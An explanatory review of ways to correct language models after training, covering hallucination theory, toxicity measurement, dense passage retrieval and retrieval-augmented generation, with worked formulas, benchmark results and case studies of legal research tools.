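# Patching language models after training: dense retrieval, retrieval-augmented generation, model editing and machine unlearning compared

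## Hallucination, toxicity and what it means to patch a model

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two well-known faults of language models are hallucination and toxicity. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the text given to the model does not support. Toxicity is abusive, hateful or demeaning output. A developer could correct the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs too much to do for every mistake. *Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Ke, Ming and Joty, 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, at over $4 million, and the cost of training a comparable model by later methods at around $0.8 million.

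Developers therefore try to correct the finished model. Dense passage retrieval finds passages close in meaning to a question, and retrieval-augmented generation gives these passages to the model to answer from. Model editing changes a particular fact inside the model, and machine unlearning trains the model to forget something it learned. The alternative to all four is integrated control, or deciding during training what the model learns and forgets.

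### How a language model works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model now has a few billion weights.

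In pretraining, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that each actual next token becomes a little more probable. The algorithm does not check whether the text is true. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out, the model picks up broad knowledge along with the errors, biases and stale information in its training data, up to a fixed cutoff date. Pretraining produces a base model, which fine-tuning then trains further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These may be requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), or pairs of answers that people or another model have ranked, which are used to make the better answer more probable (preference training).

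The model is a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds an update to those numbers. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. Researchers can read hidden states at intermediate layers and sometimes find information there that never reaches the answer.

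### Two kinds of hallucination

In an invented case, Ilse Maran, an engineer, testified as a witness at a fraud trial. A user asks a language model about her and gets the answer that a court convicted her of fraud.

That reply is false about the world, so *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and many other works would call it a factuality hallucination. If the user pastes in the court report and asks for a summary, and the model still writes that Maran was convicted, the output also contradicts the supplied text, which makes it a faithfulness hallucination. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness by consistency with the source alone, whether or not the output is true, so an output can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. For example, a model that faithfully summarises a newspaper's mistaken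 report of Maran's conviction repeats a falsehood. A model also hallucinates if it adds her date of birth, even correctly, to a summary of a report that never mentions it.

Usage varies more than this pair suggests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short web article, covers only plausible falsehoods. In an older scheme, intrinsic hallucinations were errors that a reader could detect from the input and output alone, while extrinsic ones took outside information to detect. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows a newer scheme, in which an extrinsic hallucination is one that the model's expected pretraining knowledge does not support. *Innovation* (2026) describes a formal framework in which a "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents contains. Under that definition, if those documents had wrongly reported a conviction,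 the model's claim about Maran would not count as a hallucination. That makes the definition unsuitable for anyone trying to correct the model, so "hallucination" covers both kinds here, and truth means truth about the world.

### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of hallucination, covering pretraining and what happens after it.

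The first part is a theorem, and it begins by granting the model perfect training data with no errors in it. Call the set of plausible valid statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. Any model can serve as a judge of validity: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, reject it otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half drawn at random from E. Then

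err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the judge's error rate. The term δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them. The factor of two is bookkeeping. A false statement that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True statements that the judge wrongly rejects take more work, and they give rise to the two correction terms.

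Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. When the facts follow no pattern, then, the judge can't tell true statements from false ones, and the generator makes errors too. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A judge that can only guess at random has an error rate of one half, which pushes the bound close to 1.

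Kalai and colleagues show that, in a stylised setting, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Their argument borrows from Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample seen only once to estimate the chance that the next draw would be new. The name of a trial witness whom a local paper mentioned once, or not at all, is a fact of this kind, whereas capital cities appear often and models rarely get them wrong.

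The theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate only for calibrated base models. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The one-off argument also doesn't cover every case. People mention published papers in many places, so few references should be one-offs, yet language models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, and any errors it does contain lead to more hallucinations.

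The second part is about why fine-tuning has not solved these problems. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. In the 2026 version, they tested the effect of abstaining on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it found that its answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 0.71 to 0.61. When each wrong answer lost a point, the same check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy scoring therefore penalises a remedy that reduces errors. It is plausible that developers hold back remedies for this reason, but the experiment did not test that.

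How often a model hallucinates varies with how developers build it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer, and hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models with three to fourteen billion weights. Just before each answer began, it compared the score of the most likely token to open an answer with that of the most likely token to open a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. In those cases, the hidden states contained some signal that the question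 had no answer, but that signal did not determine the outcome. Supplying missing facts therefore addresses only part of the problem, because ignorance is not the only cause of hallucination.

### Toxicity and its measurement

The second running example is a customer-service model that answers angry customers with insults. In a similar real case, the delivery firm DPD disabled part of its chatbot in January 2024 after it swore at a customer, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the firm blamed an error after a system update. That customer had prompted the bot to swear, however, while the customers in the example have only complained. Unlike the single false statement in Maran's case, which somebody can write down and correct, the fault here is a tendency that produces insults in endless wordings.

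Researchers score toxicity with human raters or, far more often, with a classifier. Since 2017 the usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive other people out of the conversation.

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single score per prompt reveals little. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had models continue each one 25 times, and reported two measures that later work still uses. Expected maximum toxicity is the worst score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-3, which had not been fine-tuned to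 avoid toxicity, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of toxic openings and 50% of harmless ones. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) adds a plain average over all continuations. The choice of measure matters because one very toxic reply among 25 barely changes the average but sets the maximum for that prompt.

The classifier's scores are not fully reliable. Gehman and colleagues compared them with their own judgements of 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and found 80% agreement. They also read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial half-toxic dataset that resembles no real body of text. Their review of 241 papers also describes worse problems. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and one abusive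 Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing each change. When other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ because the classifier changed, even if the models are equally toxic.

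The classifier also scores each text in isolation. "Try reading the manual this time" looks like mild advice unless one has read the furious complaint it answers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the classifier's last day of service, after which nobody can rerun the published scores. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written definition of harm as part of their input, which, as Hartmann and colleagues note, leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt.

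### What counts as a patch

Software engineers use "patch" for a small fix to a program already in use. For language models, the word can have a fairly exact meaning. A patch is a one-time fix, made after training to remove a known fault, and it does not adjust as the model or the world changes. It comes from outside the process that caused the fault and leaves that process unchanged.

A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation, such as "never insult a customer". It has all four features, so it is a patch, though a weak one. An output filter is also a patch, because somebody designs it once to address a known fault, even though it runs on every reply. Gehman and colleagues tried a crude version that barred GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs. The toxicity probability on harmless openings fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, since plenty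 of abuse contains no swearwords.

Further pretraining on non-toxic web text did better, bringing the figure down to 0.23. This counts as a patch, even though pretraining also introduced the toxicity, because it was a separate run that targeted a known fault and left the original training as it was.

Whether preference training counts as a patch depends on when and why it is used. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ordinary stages of making a model, and a developer who uses it before release to shape general manners is still building the model. But if the customer-service firm pulls two thousand insulting replies from its logs, pairs each with a polite one and runs a short extra round of training, the same algorithm is a patch. Methods therefore can't be classified as patches by their mathematics alone.

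Full retraining on corrected data does not count as a patch, because it addresses the cause and produces a different model. It also would not guarantee a fix, since a base model trained on error-free data still makes errors. Retrieval does not fully fit the last of the four features, because whoever maintains the document store can keep changing it.

### Two memories and three tests

A developer can correct the Maran error in either of two places. One is parametric memory, which is what the model can recall from its weights alone. The developer might alter the weights until the model outputs "witness" instead of "convicted". The other is non-parametric memory, which is text stored outside the weights that the system looks up when a question arrives. The developer would add the court report to this store and leave the weights unchanged. The false association would then remain in the model,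 and the correction would depend on the system finding the report and the model following it.

Three tests apply wherever the correction is made. Efficacy is whether the correction works on the exact prompt it was made for, so the model should now answer no to "Was Ilse Maran convicted of fraud?" Generalisation is whether it also works on paraphrases and on whatever follows from the corrected fact. The model should correctly answer "What part did Maran play in the trial?" and should not claim that she has a criminal record. Specificity is whether everything else has stayed the same. The model should still say that the man the court convicted was convicted, and its answers about other witnesses at other trials should not change. Wang and colleagues call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality", and they split generalisation in two, using "portability" for the facts that follow from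 the correction.

It is easy to pass one test with a useless model, since one that answers every question with "I don't know" will never slander Maran again. The customer-service firm faces the same problem. Its patch has to stop the insults in the logged conversations and any new ones, including those in wordings nobody has thought of. The model must still be able to refuse a refund, tell a customer that he has misread his contract, and quote an abusive message word for word in an incident report.

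## Dense passage retrieval (DPR): finding text by meaning

A correction stored outside the weights only works if the system finds it. When somebody asks what part Ilse Maran played in the trial, a search program has to find the court report among what may be millions of texts. Dense passage retrieval (DPR) is one way to do this. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a component of question-answering systems, most of which then relied on keyword search. DPR only retrieves passages, so another model has to use them to produce a corrected answer.

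### Where keyword search fails

The standard keyword method is BM25. It scores a passage p by adding up a contribution from every word t of the question q that the passage contains:

score(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) · f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·ℓ))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and ℓ is the passage's length divided by the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is large for words that few passages contain, so "Maran" counts for far more than "trial". The fraction grows with f but never reaches 1, so a tenth mention adds less than the second. The constant k₁ sets how quickly the fraction levels off, and b sets how much length lowers a long passage's score.

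BM25 can only match words that the question and the passage share. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron, contains the answer. The words "lord" and "rings" raise the passage's BM25 score, but "bad guy" does not, because the passage uses "villain" instead. Another passage about the films that contains "bad" or "guy" could therefore outrank it.

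### Two encoders and an index

DPR compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good encoder places the embeddings of texts with similar meanings close together. DPR uses a dual encoder, which has one encoder for questions and another for passages. Both are versions of BERT, a model Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words using the words on either side. BERT places a marker at the start of each text, and DPR uses the final hidden state at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, as the embedding of the whole text.

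The similarity of a question and a passage is the dot product of their embeddings:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The program computes the dot product by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the question and passage embeddings and adding up the 768 products. A cross-encoder, a single network that reads the question and the passage together, usually scores matches more accurately, but it would have to run on every passage each time a question came in. DPR's passage embeddings don't depend on the question, so the system can compute them all in advance.

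Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables and lists, and split the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. Embedding the passages took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours. A keyword index of the same text took about 30 minutes to build.

When a question arrives, only the question encoder has to run. FAISS, an open-source library for vector search, then looks for the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the question's. Its index links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards closer matches, so it doesn't have to check all 21 million passages. The server handled 995 questions a second, returning 100 passages for each. Adding the court report on Maran to such a store would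 require embedding a few more passages, but no further training.

### Training with in-batch negatives

Each training example consists of a question, a passage p⁺ that answers it and several passages p⁻ that do not. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the retriever assigns to the right passage among these candidates. Suppose a question scores 5 with its own passage and 3 and 1 with two others. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁵ gives L = log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.14, and the right passage has a probability of about 0.87. If the scores of 5 and 3 were swapped, the loss would rise to about 2.14. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the right passage's score relative to the others.

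More wrong passages make the training task harder and more useful, but the encoder has to process each of them. In-batch negatives avoid most of this processing by reusing passages across questions. DPR trains on 128 questions at a time, and the right passage for one question is almost always wrong for the other 127, so 128 passages yield 128 × 128 question-passage pairs. Karpukhin and colleagues also add one "hard negative" per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. All the questions in the batch share these 128 passages too, so each question has 255 wrong passages.

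Top-20 accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. Training with seven wrong passages per question, drawn from the whole training set, gave an accuracy of 63.1% on a development set. Taking the seven from the same batch raised it to 69.1%, using 127 raised it to 73.0%, and adding the hard negatives found by keyword search raised it to 78.0%.

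### Results in 2020 and their replication

On the test set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, DPR reached a top-20 accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. DPR trained on only 1,000 examples already did better than BM25 on the development set.

DPR scored lower than BM25 on SQuAD, at 63.2% to BM25's 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two reasons. SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which favours keyword search. The questions also come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, so the training examples are badly skewed.

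In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the released encoders with their own search software. They reproduced DPR's scores, but BM25 scored nearly seven points higher on average than the original paper had reported. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, DPR's lead over BM25 shrank from about 12 points to 2.5. Adding the two methods' scores worked better than either method alone on most datasets, reaching 82.7% on Natural Questions. Combining them helps because they find different passages. Their top-20 lists on Natural Questions overlapped by only about 6%.

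Dense retrievers have a more worrying weakness for anyone correcting facts about little-known people. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) found that they did far worse than keyword search on questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A rare name is ideal for BM25, but the encoder may never have learned to represent it distinctly. A question about Maran could easily fail in the same way. In a related thesis, *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sciavolino (2021) tried further training on seven kinds of simple question. Top-20 accuracy on those kinds rose from 48.2% to 82.3%. On seven other kinds it rose only from 59.0% to 65.3%, still below BM25's 73.8%, and on Natural Questions it fell from 80.1% to 62.3%.

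### From passages to answers

To produce answers, Karpukhin and colleagues added a reader, another BERT network that chooses one of the retrieved passages and marks where the answer starts and ends. The full system answered 41.5% of the questions in Natural Questions exactly right. ORQA, an earlier system that had used computationally intensive extra pretraining to make dense retrieval beat BM25, scored 33.3%. The two systems also had different readers, so that gap doesn't measure the retriever alone. With BM25 in place of DPR, the new reader scored 32.6%, so changing the retriever added about nine points.

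As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out, a reader can't recover an answer that the retriever failed to bring back. Even when the retriever finds the answer, the reader can miss it. DPR put the answer among the top 20 passages for 78.4% of the questions, nearly twice the share that the full system got right. The dot product also measures closeness without accounting for truth, so a newspaper's mistaken report of Maran's conviction might match "Was Ilse Maran convicted of fraud?" better than a court report that lists her as a witness. Karpukhin and colleagues measured answer accuracy but did not test whether DPR reduces hallucination or toxicity in a model that generates text from the passages.

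### What has replaced the 2020 retriever

The first improvements to DPR came from better training. Hard negatives are risky because some passages without a "correct" label do answer the question. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) checked highly ranked but unlabelled passages in MS MARCO, a large web-search dataset, and found that 70% of them were relevant. It uses a cross-encoder to remove such passages before training the dual encoder.

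Newer models have replaced BERT. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) divides them into BERT-style encoders and models adapted from text generators. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, from the second group, produces 2,560 numbers per text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a small model that places text, images and audio in one space. Most newer models still follow DPR's basic design, with one embedding per text and an index built in advance.

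The newer models can beat keyword search by a wide margin. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), a test of code search, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 put a working solution among its first ten results for all 939 queries, while BM25 did so for 42%. However, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports that BM25 beat dense retrieval on 24% of the queries in one code-search collection, though no classifier or language model it tested could identify those queries beforehand.

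The search method may also matter less when a language model runs the search as an agent, since the model can try "villain" if "bad guy" returns no results. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a well-tuned BM25 found 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence, against 79.2% for an earlier system with a dense retriever. Much of that difference may come from the language model and the number of results it read.

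### The limit of one embedding per text

However good the training, an embedding of fixed length can only support so many different sets of search results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a version of this. Take n documents, and require that for every possible set of k documents some query retrieves exactly that set. Give all embeddings length 1, and require each document in the set to score at least 2γ more than any document outside it. The number of dimensions d, meaning the number of numbers in each embedding, must then satisfy

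d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query embeddings can't overlap. All the balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes limits how many there can be.

With ten million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the bound is only 14 dimensions for pairs and 61 for sets of ten. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that, for sets of k documents, the largest possible gap approaches 1/√k as the collection grows, whatever the dimension. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents in a large collection. Retrieval can still work with a smaller gap, but small errors in the embeddings are then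 more likely to change the results.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short profiles listing what people like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes quokkas?", each with two right answers. The right answers all come from 46 of the profiles, and almost every possible pair of those 46 is the answer to a query. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the results, the best single-embedding model found 19% of the right profiles in its first 100 results, while BM25 found nearly 90%. But BM25 depended on the queries and profiles sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a 46-profile version of the dataset with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

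LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions can represent all of LIMIT's right answers if no score gap is required. Weller and colleagues themselves solved the 46-profile version with 12-dimensional embeddings adjusted directly to fit the answers, while the models that failed had hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

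The trouble seems to lie more in learning where to place a new query. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated a good query embedding for each question directly from its right answers. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved half of them. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might do better.

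One remedy is to store an embedding for every token in a document and match each of the question's tokens against them. A model of this type, after the same kind of training, found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT queries. This approach needs a larger index and makes search slower.

In Maran's case, the theorem hardly matters, because one court report is enough to correct the answer. It would matter more to someone trying to find every document in the store that repeats the false conviction, since a single query might have to retrieve hundreds of texts.

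## Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): answering from supplied text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever such as DPR finds passages for a question, and a language model writes an answer from the question and those passages. The model can draw on both its weights and the retrieved text.

### Two ways to combine documents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They kept DPR's trained encoders and its 21 million Wikipedia passages, but replaced DPR's reader, which could only select a stretch of existing text, with BART, a text generator with 400 million weights.

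For a question x, the retriever returns a handful of passages z and turns their dot products into weights p(z | x), which act as probabilities that each passage is the right one. BART reads the question with one passage at a time, so it produces a separate set of token probabilities for each passage. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them into a probability for an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

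RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y₁…y_{i−1})

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y_i | x, z, y₁…y_{i−1})

Suppose the retriever gives two documents weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With the first document, BART gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. With the second, it gives them 0.2 and 0.5. Then

RAG-Sequence: 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.504 + 0.030 = 0.534

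RAG-Token: (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.69 × 0.71 ≈ 0.490

RAG-Sequence assumes that the whole answer comes from a single document. It calculates the answer's probability under each document and averages at the end. RAG-Token averages at every token, so different tokens can come from different documents. RAG-Sequence gives the higher figure here because both tokens are more probable under the first document. If the two probabilities for the second token were swapped, each document would make one token more probable, and RAG-Token would give the higher figure, 0.407 against 0.363.

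Lewis and colleagues found a case of this kind when they had the system write quiz clues in the style of *Jeopardy!*. For Ernest Hemingway, one retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and RAG-Token mentioned both novels in one clue. Each passage mattered mostly for the first token of the novel's title. BART could complete the titles from its own weights, and it did so even without retrieval when the researchers gave it "The Sun". This is a drawback for anyone correcting an error, because the model may use its weights to complete a statement that a passage only began.

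Training needs questions and answers but no labels for the right passage. It raises the probability of the correct answer, which also raises the retriever's scores for passages that make that answer more likely. Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the question encoder but kept the passage encoder fixed, because changing it would have meant embedding all the passages again.

### Results in 2020

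RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions exactly right, compared with 41.5% for DPR and its original reader. T5, a generator with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, scored 34.5%. RAG caught on because a small model with a text store had beaten a much larger one that answered from its weights. Newer systems have since far outscored all three.

On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A reader that copies its answers from the passages would have scored zero on these questions.

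The evidence on hallucination came from human judges, who compared 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART alone. They rated RAG's clue as more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They rated both as good in 11.7% and both as poor in 17.7%, and had no majority view on the rest. The result clearly favors retrieval, but pairwise comparisons don't measure how many false statements either system made.

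### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether changing the store would change the answers. They used two indexes, their main one from the December 2018 Wikipedia and another from December 2016. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had a new holder by the later date, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With mismatched indexes, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders (2018 index) and 4% for the 2018 leaders (2016 index). The 12% may be higher because an encyclopedia still includes former leaders but not future ones.

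This is the clearest case of a fix made by replacing text. Most of the model's answers changed with the store, without any retraining, though the system got about three leaders in ten wrong even with the right index. Correcting a single error is harder. Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole encyclopedia, so most articles about a country would have agreed on who led it. If a developer only adds one court report, the store may still contain the newspaper's mistaken story about Maran.

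### How current systems differ

Most current systems do without the two formulas. A program places the retrieved passages in the prompt along with the question, and an ordinary language model reads everything at once. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this as

c = Concat(d₁, …, d_k)

y = argmax P(y | c, q; θ)

The documents d₁ to d_k are joined into one long text c, and the model, with its weights θ unchanged, produces the most probable answer y to the question q. The model's attention, rather than a separate number, now determines how much each document counts as the answer is generated. The approach needs almost no training and works with nearly any model, but it makes prompts long. Attention's computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, and models often fail to use information in the middle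 of a very long prompt, even though some accept a million tokens.

Many assistants search the live web instead of a fixed store. This gives them recent material, but the developer no longer controls the text being searched. A firm that relies on web search can't delete the mistaken story about Maran, as it could from its own document store, and has to wait for the newspaper to correct it.

Agents search repeatedly, rewording their queries as they go. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compared ordinary search-equipped models with two "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a long report. The ordinary models cited between 3 and 24 web addresses per question, while OpenAI's agent cited 41 and Google's cited 113. The agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary models.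 Google's agent accounted for the whole difference. It fabricated 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, so repeated searching does not necessarily produce more false references.

### Hallucination with and without search

Search reduces hallucination, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the questions. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give error rates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on the same three tests without and with web access. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on much harder material in *HalluHard*.

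| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, questions about particular things | GPT-5 thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | GPT-5 thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

The first three tests cover subjects that the web documents well. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many of them obscure. A second model then asks follow-up questions, so early mistakes can carry over into later answers. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for each claim. An automated judge opens the source, including any PDF, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts, so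 30% is not the share of claims that are false. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Claude had the lowest hallucination rate of any configuration, at 30%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with search was 38.2%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

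How well a system does with search also depends on the model. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers real conversations, GPT-5 thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and the older GPT-4o got 12.9% wrong, though both could browse. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect and correct hallucinations in existing text. Search helped weaker models most, but some of them still did worse than the best models did without search.

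Widely used products still produce unsupported claims. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. The cited pages did not support one in nine claims.

### Why legal research tools still hallucinate

LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that product and two from Thomson Reuters, all of which use RAG on legal databases. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test to show that they had not picked questions the tools got wrong. They graded every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

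Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday work. Ask Practical Law AI's rate also makes it look more reliable than it was, because it gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions.

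Because the tools display the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could often work out what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
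| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found the right document but misstated its contents. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it attributed to the court a position on players' intellectual property that the defendant, the game's maker, had announced. The same error with a report of Maran's trial could present a lawyer's accusation against her as a finding by the court.

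Other failures involve the passages themselves. The search may find nothing relevant, or the passages it finds may lack a fact that the answer needs, contradict what the model learned in training, or be false or out of date.

### Nothing relevant retrieved

A dense retriever returns the closest passages in the store, even when none is a good match. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool retrieved a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther and presented it as one of Wilgarten's opinions. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrowest sense, that its link worked. In another answer, the tool had to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, but used a source on "moral turpitude", a different legal idea with a similar name.

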